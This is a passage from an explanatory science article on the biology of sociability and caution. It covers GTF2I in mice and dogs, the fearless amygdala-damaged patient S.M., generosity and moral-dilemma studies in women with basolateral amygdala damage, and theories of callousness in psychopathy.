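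The difference in sociability is modest (P = 0.035, with 21 and 14 mice), and the total time spent with the mouse and the object didn't differ significantly. But if the difference is real, thin myelin can't be the general reason why losing *Gtf2i* makes mice sociable. Perhaps signals that arrive too early disrupt the same circuits as signals that arrive too late, or the two deletions affect sociability through different mechanisms. The drugs may also have changed behaviour other than by repairing myelin. Neither experiment reproduces the human condition, in which every cell is missing one of its two copies of the gene.

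### Friendly dogs

Dogs are much friendlier to people than wolves are, and differences in the same region of the genome may be part of the reason. Shepelev and colleagues review the evidence, which began with a comparison of more than 48,000 positions in dog and wolf genomes. The comparison showed a sign of selection during domestication near *GALNT17*, a gene just outside the stretch of DNA that people with Williams syndrome usually lack.

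In 2017, Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues examined the region more closely and found 89 places where some animals had an inserted piece of DNA. Four of these insertions were associated with how much attention the animals paid to people. Two were in *GALNT17*, one in *GTF2I* and one in *GTF2IRD1*.

This is suggestive but not strong evidence. With 89 insertions to test, about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the result needs a stricter threshold or replication. Dogs and wolves also differ throughout their genomes, so any variant that is common in dogs and rare in wolves will tend to correlate with friendliness in comparisons of the two, whether or not it has any effect. Comparisons among dogs avoid this problem, and Shepelev and colleagues report that dogs with more copies of the insertions in *GALNT17* are more sociable. They also mention a proposal to use one of these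 insertions to select puppies for guide dog training.

The biology doesn't closely match Williams syndrome either. Dogs haven't lost the genes. The insertion in *GTF2I* is the ancestral wolf version, and animals that have it are less friendly to people. It brings two distant parts of the gene into contact, which changes how cells assemble the gene's messenger RNA but not how much of it they make. Lower *GALNT17* activity goes with friendliness in dogs, but mice without the gene are less social than normal. Shepelev and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the mice had lost the gene completely, or because friendliness towards people differs from friendliness towards one's own species.

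### Regulating sociability without describing it

Even if *GTF2I* is the main cause of the friendliness in Williams syndrome, it contains no information about what a person looks like or why a smile is pleasant. In myelin-making cells alone, Levy and colleagues found 10,467 places where its protein binds to DNA. Many of these may have no effect, but changing the amount of the protein could still alter the activity of many genes at once. Chen and colleagues report that the dose of *GTF2I* accounts for 10% to 20% of the abnormal gene activity in stem cells from people with the deletion or duplication.

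The number of copies of *Gtf2i* also affects how neurons grow. Deurloo, Turlova and colleagues (2018), in *Transcription Factor 2I Regulates Neuronal Development via TRPC3 in 7q11.23 Disorder Models*, grew cortical neurons from mice with one, two or three copies of the gene. Neurons with one copy had longer axons (the fibres that carry signals to other cells) with more branches, and neurons with three had shorter axons with fewer branches. Martin and colleagues found no such symmetry in behaviour. Deurloo and colleagues think the cause is calcium, which neurons need in the right amount to grow. TFII-I normally helps keep a type of calcium channel away from the cell's surface, so with less of it, more channels reach the surface and can let calcium in. *Neuronal Gtf2i deletion alters mitochondrial and autophagic properties* found that removing the gene from neurons also damages their mitochondria,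 which supply cells with energy.

None of these processes is specifically social. *GTF2I* most likely changes the strength of circuits that other genes and experience have built, so identifying it doesn't explain how the brain recognises people or what makes them rewarding. Williams syndrome still supports the idea that genes influence social drives, since children with the condition don't learn to be so friendly from their families.

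It is also unclear whether the friendliness comes from more reward or less fear. Martin and colleagues suggest that *GTF2I* might act in the amygdala and in a dopamine pathway involved in reward. The gene is active in both, so losing a copy could strengthen social reward and weaken social fear at the same time.

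## Sensing threat from people: patient S.M. and amygdala damage

The genes missing in Williams syndrome act in many parts of the brain, so the syndrome can't show what any single structure contributes to caution. S.M.'s case is more informative because Urbach-Wiethe disease has destroyed her amygdala but spared nearly all the tissue around it. Calcification usually begins around age ten, and S.M. remembers being afraid before that age but not after.

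S.M.'s case helped make the amygdala famous as the brain's fear centre. Later experiments with her and a few other patients suggest that the amygdala has a narrower role. It helps people look for signs of danger around them and respond with caution, but other parts of the brain can produce fear without it.

### Fearful faces and untrustworthy ones

S.M. became well known when *Impaired recognition of emotion in facial expressions following bilateral damage* (Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues, 1994) reported that she had trouble recognising fear in other people's faces. In a follow-up, *Fear and the Human Amygdala* (Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues, 1995), S.M. and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain rated 39 photographs of faces from 0 to 5 for happiness, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. S.M.'s average rating for fear in frightened faces was five standard deviations below that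 of the other patients. Her ratings for surprise were just as far below and her ratings for anger were three standard deviations below, while those for the other emotions were close to normal.

S.M. understood what fear was. She knew that people are afraid in dark alleys and that a frightened person's heart pounds. She had taken a drawing course and could skilfully draw faces showing five other emotions from memory, but she said she did not know what an afraid face would look like. After repeated prompting, she drew a cowering figure with its hair standing on end.

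She didn't have a general problem with faces either, since she recognised all 19 of the acquaintances the researchers showed her. Two patients with damage to one temporal lobe could read expressions but had trouble recognising familiar people. Together, these cases show a double dissociation between knowing who someone is and knowing what they feel. Adolphs, in *What does the amygdala contribute to social cognition?* (2010), adds that S.M. can recognise fear from a person's voice or posture.

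*The human amygdala in social judgment* (Adolphs, Tranel and Damasio, 1998) tested whether people with amygdala damage can tell whom to avoid. Three patients with complete damage to both amygdalae found strangers in photographs more approachable and trustworthy than comparison participants did. The difference was greatest for the faces that other people trusted least. But the patients judged people normally from verbal descriptions, so they still knew what sort of person deserves caution.

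People's looks are a poor guide to their honesty, so disagreeing with others about a photograph isn't necessarily a mistake. But S.M. makes the same kind of judgement in daily life, where it can harm her. According to Caltech, she often trusted people who didn't deserve it.

### Where S.M. looks

It was unclear why S.M. had so much more trouble recognising fear than happiness. *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005) found that she doesn't spontaneously look at people's eyes, whatever their expression. This affects fear most because the eyes are the most important feature for identifying it. When told to look at the eyes, she recognised fearful faces as well as anyone else.

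Adolphs and colleagues proposed in 1995 that the amygdala links the sight of a frightened face to what a person knows about fear. But looking at the eyes helped S.M. recognize fear, which it shouldn't have done if she had lost that link. So the knowledge and the link must both survive elsewhere in her brain, and she lacks the tendency to look at the eyes. Adolphs, quoted by BioEd Online, called this "a radical rethink of amygdala function".

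A later study, *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from abnormal bottom-up attention* (2011), found that S.M.'s gaze was most unusual when she first looked at a face. The amygdala may therefore be most important for directing the eyes quickly, before a person has decided what to look at.

Missing information in the eyes could also explain why these patients trust strangers, because they might overlook a hostile stare. *An Enhanced Default Approach Bias Following Amygdala Lesions in Humans* tested three patients with photographs of faces, both unaltered and with the features hidden. If the patients were too trusting only because they missed information in the eyes, they should have judged the altered faces as other people did, but they still leaned more towards approach. Harrison (2015), in a thesis that includes this research, calls this a "basic approach bias". So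 people with a healthy amygdala seem to be somewhat wary of a stranger even when they have almost no information about the person, and these patients are less wary.

### Personal space

In 2009, Adolphs's laboratory measured how close S.M. likes people to stand. An experimenter walked towards her from 4.7 metres away, and S.M. indicated where she felt most comfortable. She chose an average distance of 0.34 metres, measured chin to chin. The comparison group averaged 0.64 metres after the researchers excluded the three people who preferred the most space, and none of the 20 comparison participants chose less than 0.44 metres on any trial. When a man she had never met stood unusually close to her during a conversation, S.M. rated her discomfort at 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, while he rated his own at 7.

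S.M. felt no discomfort when standing close to people, but she partly understood that others did, and she cared about it. She said she didn't want to make the experimenter uncomfortable by standing too close. When asked what distance other people would prefer, she chose 0.47 metres, which was an underestimate but longer than the distance she preferred herself.

Scans of healthy people fit this result. The Transmitter's *Amygdala found to govern notion of personal space* reports that the amygdala was more active in eight volunteers when they knew the experimenter was standing beside the scanner than when he was 15 feet away. They couldn't see him, so knowing he was near was enough to increase the activity.

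Discomfort at closeness might be innate, or people might need the amygdala to learn that those who come too close can be unpleasant. S.M.'s case can't show which is true because nobody knows exactly when she lost her amygdala, or how much she had already learned about personal space by then.

Other parts of the temporal lobe also seem to affect personal space. In *Personal space regulation is affected by unilateral temporal lesions beyond the amygdala* (2022), Dureux, Zigiotto and colleagues tested three men after surgery on one side of the brain. One had lost about 64% of his left amygdala, while the other two had lost 1% or less of theirs. All three let people come closer than ten healthy men did. But the researchers tested the patients in Italy and the healthy men in France, and customs about personal space differ between countries. One patient was also tested only a month after his operation.

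### Snakes, a haunted house and carbon dioxide

Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, tried to frighten S.M. directly. She had told them for years that she hated snakes, but in an exotic pet shop she held one for over three minutes and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times if she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they could bite, and the researchers had to stop her from touching a tarantula. At a haunted house, she led a group of five women she had just met through the dark corridors. She rated her fear at 0 throughout, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and poked one in the head, which frightened the actor.

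Ten clips from scary films also produced little or no fear in S.M., though she correctly expected that they would scare most people. Clips chosen to cause disgust, anger, sadness, happiness or surprise did produce those emotions in her. For three months, a handheld computer prompted her at random times to rate 50 emotions. Across 156 sets of ratings, she consistently gave "afraid", "scared", "fearful" and "nervous" the lowest possible score.

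People have held S.M. up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she was nearly killed in an act of domestic violence. She was upset and angry about these events but denied feeling fear. She also has great difficulty learning to avoid dangerous situations.

S.M. seems to have lost both social and non-social fear, whereas most people with Williams syndrome are unafraid of strangers but often anxious about other things. The two kinds of fear may still depend on separate mechanisms, because damage as extensive as hers could easily destroy both mechanisms if they lie close together.

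Her behaviour in the pet shop also fits poorly with the idea that the amygdala's main job is to direct attention to threats. S.M. noticed the snakes at once and could hardly leave them alone. Feinstein and colleagues similarly argue that her heightened interest is hard to reconcile with theories that the amygdala is critical for detecting what is important. Perhaps her amygdala damage makes her miss subtle signs of threat, such as those in people's eyes, but not conspicuous ones. Even if so, she must lack something else too, because she can see a danger, describe it correctly and still walk towards it.

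In 2013, Feinstein and his team did frighten her. S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that all three panicked, gasping and trying to tear off their masks, while only three of the 12 healthy participants did. According to Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013), S.M. had not felt fear since childhood.

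This surprised the researchers because in mice the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide and triggers fear. But two years earlier, Feinstein and colleagues had suggested that danger signals from inside the body might cause fear through the brainstem instead. In a later experiment, an adrenaline-like drug made two of the three patients anxious and one of them panic, so the effect isn't limited to carbon dioxide.

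The University of Iowa team suggested that a healthy amygdala might normally hold panic back, because all three patients panicked but only three of the 12 other people did. The evidence for this is thin. If the amygdala made no difference, there would still be about a 4% chance that all three patients were among the six people who panicked (20 of the 455 possible groups of three). The patients' panic is much more informative as proof that people can feel intense fear without a working amygdala.

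Before they inhaled the gas, many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their hearts beat faster, but the patients showed no fear. They could feel terror, but seeing the mask and knowing what was coming didn't trigger it. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux told Nature that there is plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to responses to threats, but very little that it generates the conscious experience of fear.

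Todd and Anderson (2009) had already suggested seeing the amygdala as a hub connecting networks that respond to emotionally important people, objects and events, rather than as an automatic threat detector. This theory is vaguer than the older one and so harder to refute, but it is consistent with S.M. finding snakes fascinating, ignoring eyes and panicking when she can't breathe.

### Twins with the same damage

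Much of this account rests on S.M., and other patients with amygdala damage don't always resemble her. In *Recognition of facial emotion in nine individuals with bilateral amygdala damage*, Adolphs and Tranel found that some of the nine recognised fearful faces without trouble, but most had trouble with fear and several other negative emotions. None had trouble with happy faces. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* says that half of reported patients recognise fear normally.

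Differences in the extent of the damage might explain this, but they can't explain the results Becker, Mihov and colleagues reported in *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala* (2012). They tested 36-year-old identical twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease. The damaged area measured 1.12 cubic centimetres in one twin and 1.15 in the other. Both had lost the whole basolateral amygdala but kept small parts of the rest.

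The second twin misjudged 92% of fearful faces, compared with 16% for healthy women, while the first twin's performance was normal. Frightening pictures made the first twin startle more strongly at a sudden noise, as they do in most people, but didn't have this effect on the second twin. The first twin had 17 people in her social network and the second had nine, matching the lowest number in the comparison group.

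When the first twin looked at fearful faces in a scanner, parts of her premotor and parietal cortex responded more strongly than in healthy women. These areas help people learn by watching others. Becker and colleagues think these areas have taken over some of the amygdala's functions. This is plausible, but the extra activity might accompany her ability without causing it. A simpler possibility is that she has learned to look at people's eyes. That could explain why she recognises fear in faces, but not why frightening scenes make her startle normally.

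Whatever the explanation, amygdala damage can affect two people's social lives differently, even when they have the same genes. S.M.'s case therefore shows only one possible outcome of losing the amygdala.

### Monkeys that lose the amygdala early or late

In monkeys, researchers can choose when to damage the amygdala and check that they have damaged little else. In the 1930s, Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed large parts of the temporal lobes on both sides, so the damage extended well beyond the amygdala. Their monkeys approached, mounted and tried to eat almost anything. Later researchers, including Amaral, Bauman and colleagues, injected a toxin that kills neurons in the amygdala but spares the nerve fibres passing through it. Adolphs reviews such experiments, in which the effects are much milder than those Klüver and Bucy saw.

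Adult monkeys with amygdala damage are less cautious with snakes and human strangers. In one experiment, they were friendlier than usual when paired with a healthy monkey, which responded by approaching and grooming them more. In groups of four, they didn't get this extra attention, and the other monkeys were slightly more tense and avoidant around them. Perhaps an incautious monkey is pleasant company in a pair but causes trouble in a group, where it has to keep track of who might attack whom.

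As mentioned in the discussion of Williams syndrome, monkeys that lose the amygdala soon after birth show more social fear than healthy infants do. They grimace and scream more when they meet other monkeys, though their behaviour seems to change as they grow up.

So monkeys can fear each other without an amygdala, just as S.M. can panic without one. The amygdala may help monkeys learn which companions are safe as well as which are dangerous. An infant that can't learn this might treat every encounter as a threat, whereas a monkey injured as an adult has already learned that most are harmless. This is speculative, but it would explain why the same injury can make infants too fearful of other monkeys and adults not fearful enough.

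In both cases, the monkeys keep nearly all of their normal social behaviours but use them at the wrong times. This suggests interest in others doesn't depend on the amygdala the way caution does. There is at least one exception, since females that lost the amygdala soon after birth take less interest in infants.

### Whether amygdala damage causes autism

In some earlier experiments, by contrast, monkeys with amygdala damage avoided company, made little eye contact and didn't play normally. These results, together with unusual amygdala activity in autistic people, encouraged the theory that a faulty amygdala causes the social difficulties of autism. S.M. seems to fit this theory too, because she doesn't look at people's eyes and has trouble reading faces.

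*Does bilateral damage to the human amygdala produce autistic symptoms?* (Paul, Corsello and colleagues, 2010) tested the theory directly in S.M. and A.P., a 23-year-old woman who had lost about half of her amygdala on each side. An experienced examiner gave both women the ADOS, a standard assessment in which the examiner talks with a person and scores their behaviour. The women also completed a questionnaire about social difficulties.

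| Measure (higher means more autistic traits) | S.M. | A.P. | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADOS, communication and social interaction | 3 | 0 | 7 or more for the autism spectrum |
| ADOS, repetitive behaviour and narrow interests | 0 | 0 | – |
| Questionnaire on social difficulties | 54 | 18 | Average of 31 for women and 100 for autistic children and adolescents |

Neither woman came close to an autism diagnosis. A.P. had a teaching job and no apparent social problems. S.M. behaved oddly, but mostly by being too familiar. She often touched the examiner, whom she had just met, and joked with her as if they were old friends. The examiner also judged S.M.'s eye contact typical, although eye-tracking in real conversations shows that she looks at people's mouths. A clinician could evidently miss the same difference in an autistic person.

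Paul and colleagues conclude that amygdala damage isn't enough to cause autism, and suggest that abnormal connections between the amygdala and other regions may matter more. Their result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but autism begins in early childhood, whereas both women probably had a working amygdala until about the age of ten, by which time they had learned a great deal about people. An amygdala faulty from birth might do more harm. The best evidence on that comes from the monkeys with very early damage, which seem frightened of others rather than uninterested in them.

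### What S.M. keeps

S.M. still has feelings for other people. Nautilus describes her as "unstintingly cheerful", and Adolphs reports that she shows concern and maternal emotions towards her children, which also means she doesn't value everyone equally, as someone who approached people indiscriminately might. She scored 42 on an empathy questionnaire, about half a standard deviation below the average for women and well above the average for autistic women.

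S.M.'s warmth makes it unlikely that people care about each other only because they fear the consequences of not caring. She has been the victim of many crimes but has never been convicted of one, so a lack of fear evidently isn't enough to make someone a psychopath. But her concern for her children doesn't show how she would weigh a stranger's interests against her own. Researchers have tested this in the South African patients with damage to only part of the amygdala.

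S.M. may lack more than fear. In the three months of ratings, she also consistently gave the lowest score to "guilty" and "ashamed", two emotions that help people treat each other well. But Feinstein and colleagues didn't collect ratings from healthy people, so she may simply have had little to feel guilty about.

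## Weighing other people's interests: damage to the basolateral amygdala

When Jack van Honk's team began testing South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, they expected the patients to be as fearless as S.M. David Terburg, a member of the team, recalls in a Knowable Magazine article that they "got totally opposite results". The patients seemed calm and good-natured, but they reacted more strongly than usual to threats, and many were anxious.

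Unlike S.M., these patients have damage mainly in the basolateral amygdala, which links what a person perceives to its value and consequences, so they are useful for studying how people weigh others' interests against their own. In different experiments they have been more generous than their neighbours, less generous, and unwilling to kill one person to save thousands. Van Honk and his colleagues think the patients behave in all these ways because they can't adjust their decisions to the circumstances, but this explanation fits some of the results badly.

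### Why partial damage can increase fear

In 2012, Terburg and colleagues reported that the patients were unusually alert to signs of threat in other people, even signs they weren't conscious of seeing. Later, de Gelder, Terburg and Morgan found that patients had great difficulty ignoring a threatening posture when asked to judge only a facial expression (*The role of human basolateral amygdala in ambiguous social threat perception*).

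The team proposes that the basolateral part holds back the central-medial part's fast defensive reactions, such as freezing, when another response would work better. Someone who loses only the basolateral part therefore restrains these reactions too little. S.M. lost both parts, so she has little left to start them with.

*The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape* (Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues, 2018) tested this in five patients and 14 healthy people. A picture on a screen rushed towards the participants, who could avoid an electric shock by pressing a button in time. Escape was easy in one condition and impossible in another. In a third, the researchers kept adjusting the speed so that participants would escape about half the time. While participants waited for the attack, a sudden noise made them blink, and the strength of the blink showed how much the threat had heightened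 their reflexes.

Healthy people blinked less strongly when they had a chance of escape than when they had none, whereas the patients blinked equally strongly in both cases. This fits the idea that the basolateral amygdala suppresses passive reactions when a person needs to act. But because the speed was adjustable, the researchers couldn't tell whether the patients were worse at escaping.

The evidence from rats is more direct. When the researchers temporarily silenced the basolateral amygdala, rats froze more and escaped less often from an imminent shock, but escaped normally when they had plenty of time. A drug that activated certain neurons in the central amygdala restored their escapes. The basolateral amygdala therefore seems to restrain freezing through the central amygdala, at least in rats.

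The two-part account also fits the identical twins from the previous section, who have lost most of the amygdala. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* found that at 40 they behaved less anxiously than healthy women. If the account is right, a person with damage only to the central-medial part should react too little to threats but still understand their consequences, but nobody seems to have found such a person.

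### Trusting without expecting a return

In a trust game, an investor decides how much money to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount, usually by three, and the partner chooses how much to give back. An investor who sends a lot profits if the partner shares fairly, but can lose money otherwise.

*Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (2013) reported that three of the South African women sent strangers about twice as much money as healthy people did. The women didn't expect more money back or consider people more trustworthy, so excessive trust like S.M.'s doesn't seem to explain their generosity. They didn't take unusual risks in a non-social task either. Perhaps they just wanted the strangers to have the money.

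That generosity disappeared when the women played repeatedly. In *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning* (2019), Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues had five patients and 17 healthy people play 52 rounds with two partners, one generous and one selfish. In each round, the participant could send 1 to 10 units.

| Group | Average sent to generous partner | Average sent to selfish partner |
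|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5.33 | 5.15 |
| Healthy people | 7.51 | 4.14 |

Across the two partners, the patients sent an average of 5.24 units and the healthy people 5.83, so the patients weren't more generous overall. They earned less because they treated the two partners alike.

The patients may still have known which partner was which. Near the end, they rated their trust in the generous partner at 63 out of 100 and in the selfish one at 35, but these ratings were unrelated to how much they sent. Because there were only five patients and their ratings varied widely, this is weak evidence that they had the knowledge and failed to use it. The pattern resembles S.M.'s behaviour in the pet shop, where she could describe the danger but didn't act on it.

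The participants also bought tickets for two raffles with the same pattern of wins and losses as the trust game. The patients learned to buy more tickets for the good raffle. But in the last round they still bought an average of 7.6 tickets for the bad one, while healthy people had cut back to 2.2. Rosenberger and colleagues conclude that the basolateral amygdala is necessary for all learning from experience with people, but in other situations only for learning from losses. If so, some of the patients' apparent social problem is a more general failure to learn from bad outcomes.

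### Refusing to sacrifice one person for many

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, put this dilemma to five patients with such damage and 11 healthy people from the same area, with similar IQs and the same religion. All 11 healthy people would flip the switch, and none of the patients would. In another dilemma, killing one person in a vaccine test would save millions. Ten of the 11 healthy people would do it, and none of the patients would.

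Across the dilemmas that involved sacrificing a life, the patients agreed to the sacrifice 61 percentage points less often. The gap didn't depend on whether they had to touch the victim or whether their own life was at stake. On moral dilemmas where nobody had to die, the gap was only 8 points and not statistically significant. One exception was a dilemma about encouraging people to take a vaccine that would protect many but make a few ill. More than half of each group said yes, perhaps because no victim was identifiable and people could refuse the vaccine.

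Van Honk and colleagues explain the refusals by distinguishing two ways of making decisions. One is to predict the results of each action and compare them. The other is to rely on a value that past experience has attached to the action itself, such as the feeling that killing is terrible. They propose that the first depends on the basolateral amygdala, and that the patients therefore have only the second.

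The patients' explanations of their choices fit this account, but they also suggest a simpler one. The women understood that more people would die if they did nothing, and four of the five said they couldn't make the sacrifice because it was too upsetting or painful. So they may be able to weigh outcomes well but feel an unusually strong aversion to causing harm. They also answered 18 non-moral dilemmas much as healthy people did, which would be surprising if they had a general problem comparing outcomes.

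A dilemma without any killing could help separate these explanations. If a rescuer has time to reach either one drowning person or five others, saving the five doesn't require harming anyone. Someone strongly averse to causing harm would probably choose the five, while someone who can't use outcomes to decide would probably have no clear preference.

Refusing to kill an innocent person is also a respectable moral position, so the refusals aren't mistakes in themselves. But the sharp difference between these women and their neighbours still needs explaining. Brain damage doesn't always make people more likely to refuse. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people evaluate their options, are more willing than usual to sacrifice someone in the same dilemmas.

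### How generosity falls with social distance

Most people would give more to a close friend than to a stranger. Psychologists call the decline social discounting and often describe it with a formula that Strombach (2013) credits to Jones and Rachlin:

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here *N* is the social distance between two people, *v* is how much one of them values a reward for the other, and *V* is that value at a distance of zero. *k* sets how quickly the value falls as distance increases. The table shows *v* for *V* = 100 and two invented values of *k*.

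| Social distance | Value if k = 0.05 | Value if k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 (closest person) | 100/1.05 = 95.2 | 100/1.2 = 83.3 |
| N = 10 | 100/1.5 = 66.7 | 100/3 = 33.3 |
| N = 50 (someone you barely know) | 100/3.5 = 28.6 | 100/11 = 9.1 |

Raising *k* makes little difference for the closest person but cuts the value of a reward for someone at a distance of 50 by more than two-thirds, so a person with a high *k* cares about a small circle of people. Lowering *V* would instead reduce every value by the same proportion, as in someone who doesn't care much about anybody.

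In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) compared how five patients with this damage and 16 healthy people shared money. Each participant chose eight people at social distances from 1 (the person they felt closest to) to 100 (a random stranger), then decided how much of a sum of money to share with each. The patients gave less overall, and their generosity fell more steeply with distance. Empathy, personality and social network size didn't explain these differences.

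The patients were as generous as healthy people towards those they were close to, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How does our brain regulate generosity?*. That looks like a higher *k* with a normal *V*. But one of the five was ungenerous even towards her closest friend, which looks more like a low *V*. Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025) also found steeper social discounting in adults with severe psychopathic traits (*Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*).

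### Squeezing as hard for strangers as for loved ones

In November 2025, Kalenscher and van Honk began a follow-up in which the women squeezed a handheld device instead of dividing money. The harder they squeezed, the more money someone else earned. Nautilus reports that people without amygdala damage squeeze much harder for those they love than for strangers, but the women squeezed equally hard for both. The results are unpublished.

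If we treat the strength of the squeeze as a measure of value, the patients' *k* is about zero in this test, although it was unusually high when they shared money. Caring less about strangers can't be the whole explanation, because the patients would then squeeze less for strangers than for people close to them. They can also tell close people from distant ones, because they shared money very differently with the two.

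The two tests differ because a woman loses every coin she shares, while squeezing takes only effort. Kalenscher thinks the patients can't trade off their own benefit against someone else's. On this interpretation, they default to keeping the money when the two conflict, unless the other person is very close to them. When they have no money to give up, they help everyone equally.

He makes a broader version of this argument in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, written before the grip test. A healthy basolateral amygdala helps people build a model of how the social world works and adjust their behaviour to it. Without a healthy one, people rely on simple default strategies, some of which may date from childhood. The default might be to assume others are trustworthy in the trust game, and never to harm anyone in moral dilemmas.

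On this view, the basolateral amygdala calibrates how kind people are in a particular situation, rather than making them kind or selfish. Kalenscher sees signs of poor calibration in the daily life of a patient called Maria, who was caring for two orphans, apparently unrelated to her, when he visited. He thinks she may help people without the usual regard for context, which would make her reliable but easy to exploit. Many people with a healthy amygdala also take in orphans, so her case is only an illustration.

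### Whether failed calibration explains the results

Elizabeth Phelps, a Harvard psychologist who isn't involved in the research, told Knowable Magazine that she finds the emerging theory intriguing but isn't entirely convinced yet. She does think van Honk connects his work well with animal research.

One reason to doubt the theory is that the patients adjusted to social distance more than healthy people did, so their steep social discounting isn't a failure to adjust. The theory could explain this if patients kept the money by default except when the other person was close to them, but a theory that allows a different default for each game can explain almost any result.

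Some of the proposed defaults also conflict with the same researchers' other work. In the first trust game, the women expected no more money back than healthy people did, so an assumption that others were trustworthy can't explain why they sent money. In 2022, van Honk and colleagues suggested that the patients don't prioritise themselves over others, but the 2025 explanation is that they prioritise themselves by default.

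The animal evidence is mixed as well. Kalenscher's team had found that rats often prefer treats for both themselves and another rat to a treat for themselves alone. Rats with basolateral damage showed no such preference, even though they gave up nothing by helping and so had no trade-off to misjudge. In the grip test, the women also had no money to lose, but they helped strangers as much as loved ones.

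The theory would be more convincing if it predicted a result in advance. For example, a woman who follows the rule "keep the money unless the person is very close" should give generously to a few people and about equally little to everyone else, whereas a higher *k* would make giving decline smoothly with social distance. For the grip test, the researchers could vary how much money each squeeze earns. If the women squeeze equally hard whatever the reward, their difficulty isn't specific to social distance.

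### The same few women

The South African experiments are not independent, because the same women take part repeatedly. The three patients in *Paradoxical Facilitation of Working Memory after Basolateral Amygdala Damage* seem to be among the five whom Rosenberger and colleagues tested, since their patient numbers match and each is six years older in Rosenberger's study.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the clearest results. If five of 16 people refuse to divert the trolley, the probability that they are exactly the five patients by chance is 1 in 4,368. The greater problem is that the patients share more than brain damage. The disease also affects their voices and skin, and some have known the researchers for years. Maria has known van Honk for more than 15 years, and greeted him on one visit by saying she had missed him. Someone with that history might treat an experiment about generosity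 differently from a neighbour who has just joined the comparison group, even though local people ran many of the tests.

Other research groups can study more patients, but the damage is usually less precise. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* tested 20 people with amygdala lesions, who were still motivated to empathise. Unlike both comparison groups, they didn't find sharing someone's feelings more unpleasant than a task without empathy. This supports the view that concern for others can survive amygdala damage, but the study didn't test how people divide that concern between friends and strangers.

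Brain imaging can be done without patients who have amygdala damage, who are scarce. *Basolateral and central amygdala orchestrate how we learn whom to trust* found that these two parts of the amygdala were active in different phases of a trust game. This is further evidence that they have different functions, although a scan can't show whether either part is necessary for learning whom to trust.

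## Responding to other people's distress: psychopathy

The South African women described in the previous section refused to kill one person even to save thousands, whereas some people with psychopathy badly hurt others for very little. Yet the best-known explanation of psychopathy is a poorly working amygdala, the same structure that disease has damaged in those women.

People with psychopathy probably react less than others to distress, at least when nothing prompts them to pay attention to it. It is much less certain that they are unable to react, or that the amygdala is responsible for the weaker reaction.

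### How researchers measure psychopathy

An assessor scores Hare's checklist by interviewing the person and reading their institutional files. Most of the 20 items fall into two groups, called factors. Factor 1 covers personality, including superficial charm, deceit, and a lack of remorse and empathy. Factor 2 covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life, including poor self-control and offending since adolescence. A charming, remorseless fraudster could therefore have the same total score as a hot-tempered thief who feels deep regret.

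*Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* (Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata, 2025) reports that researchers have linked Factor 1 to weak reactions to distress and Factor 2 to unusually strong ones. If so, a study that uses only total psychopathy scores could find no relationship because the two effects cancel out.

Studies of the general population mostly use questionnaires because detailed files are hard to get outside prisons and forensic hospitals. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which questionnaires and clinical ratings of Factor 1 traits shared less than 3% of their variance, a correlation below about 0.17. People with psychopathic traits may lie about themselves or lack insight, and each questionnaire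 defines psychopathy differently.

The samples also differ, so a finding in prisoners may not apply to students, or vice versa. Prison samples include only offenders who were caught, and many prisoners have other psychiatric disorders that could affect their emotions. Student samples have fewer such problems but probably include hardly anyone with severe psychopathy.

### Three explanations of callousness

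In 1995, the psychologist James Blair proposed that humans have a violence inhibition mechanism. Some animals stop attacking when their opponent submits, and Blair suggested that tears or a frightened face have a similar effect on people. When a boy hits his sister and she cries, the mechanism makes him stop and feel bad. After this happens several times, even the thought of hitting her is unpleasant. A boy without the mechanism could still learn that hitting is against the rules, but his sister's tears would not make him stop or feel bad.

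David Lykken proposed that the main problem in people with psychopathy is a "below average endowment of innate fearfulness", so the prospect of punishment doesn't deter them, especially when they could gain something. Other people's distress has no special role in this theory.

Joseph Newman's explanation is that people with psychopathy, once they are concentrating on a goal, fail to take in anything unrelated to it. A burglar busy opening a safe might barely notice the terrified owner, although he would react normally if something drew his attention to her.

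In simplified form, the theories make these predictions about how people with psychopathy should react:

| Theory | To another person's distress | To a threat to themselves | When told to attend to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence inhibition (Blair) | Weakly | Normally | No change |
| Low fear (Lykken) | No specific prediction | Weakly | No change |
| Narrow attention (Newman) | Weakly if busy with something else | Weakly if busy with something else | Normally |

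### Reactions to distress and threat

People sweat slightly when something arouses them, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. Blair (1997), in *The Psychopathic Individual*, measured this response in 18 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 without it while they looked at slides of threatening things, neutral things and people in distress. The prisoners with psychopathy responded less to distress than the others did, but the groups didn't differ in their responses to the threatening or neutral slides.

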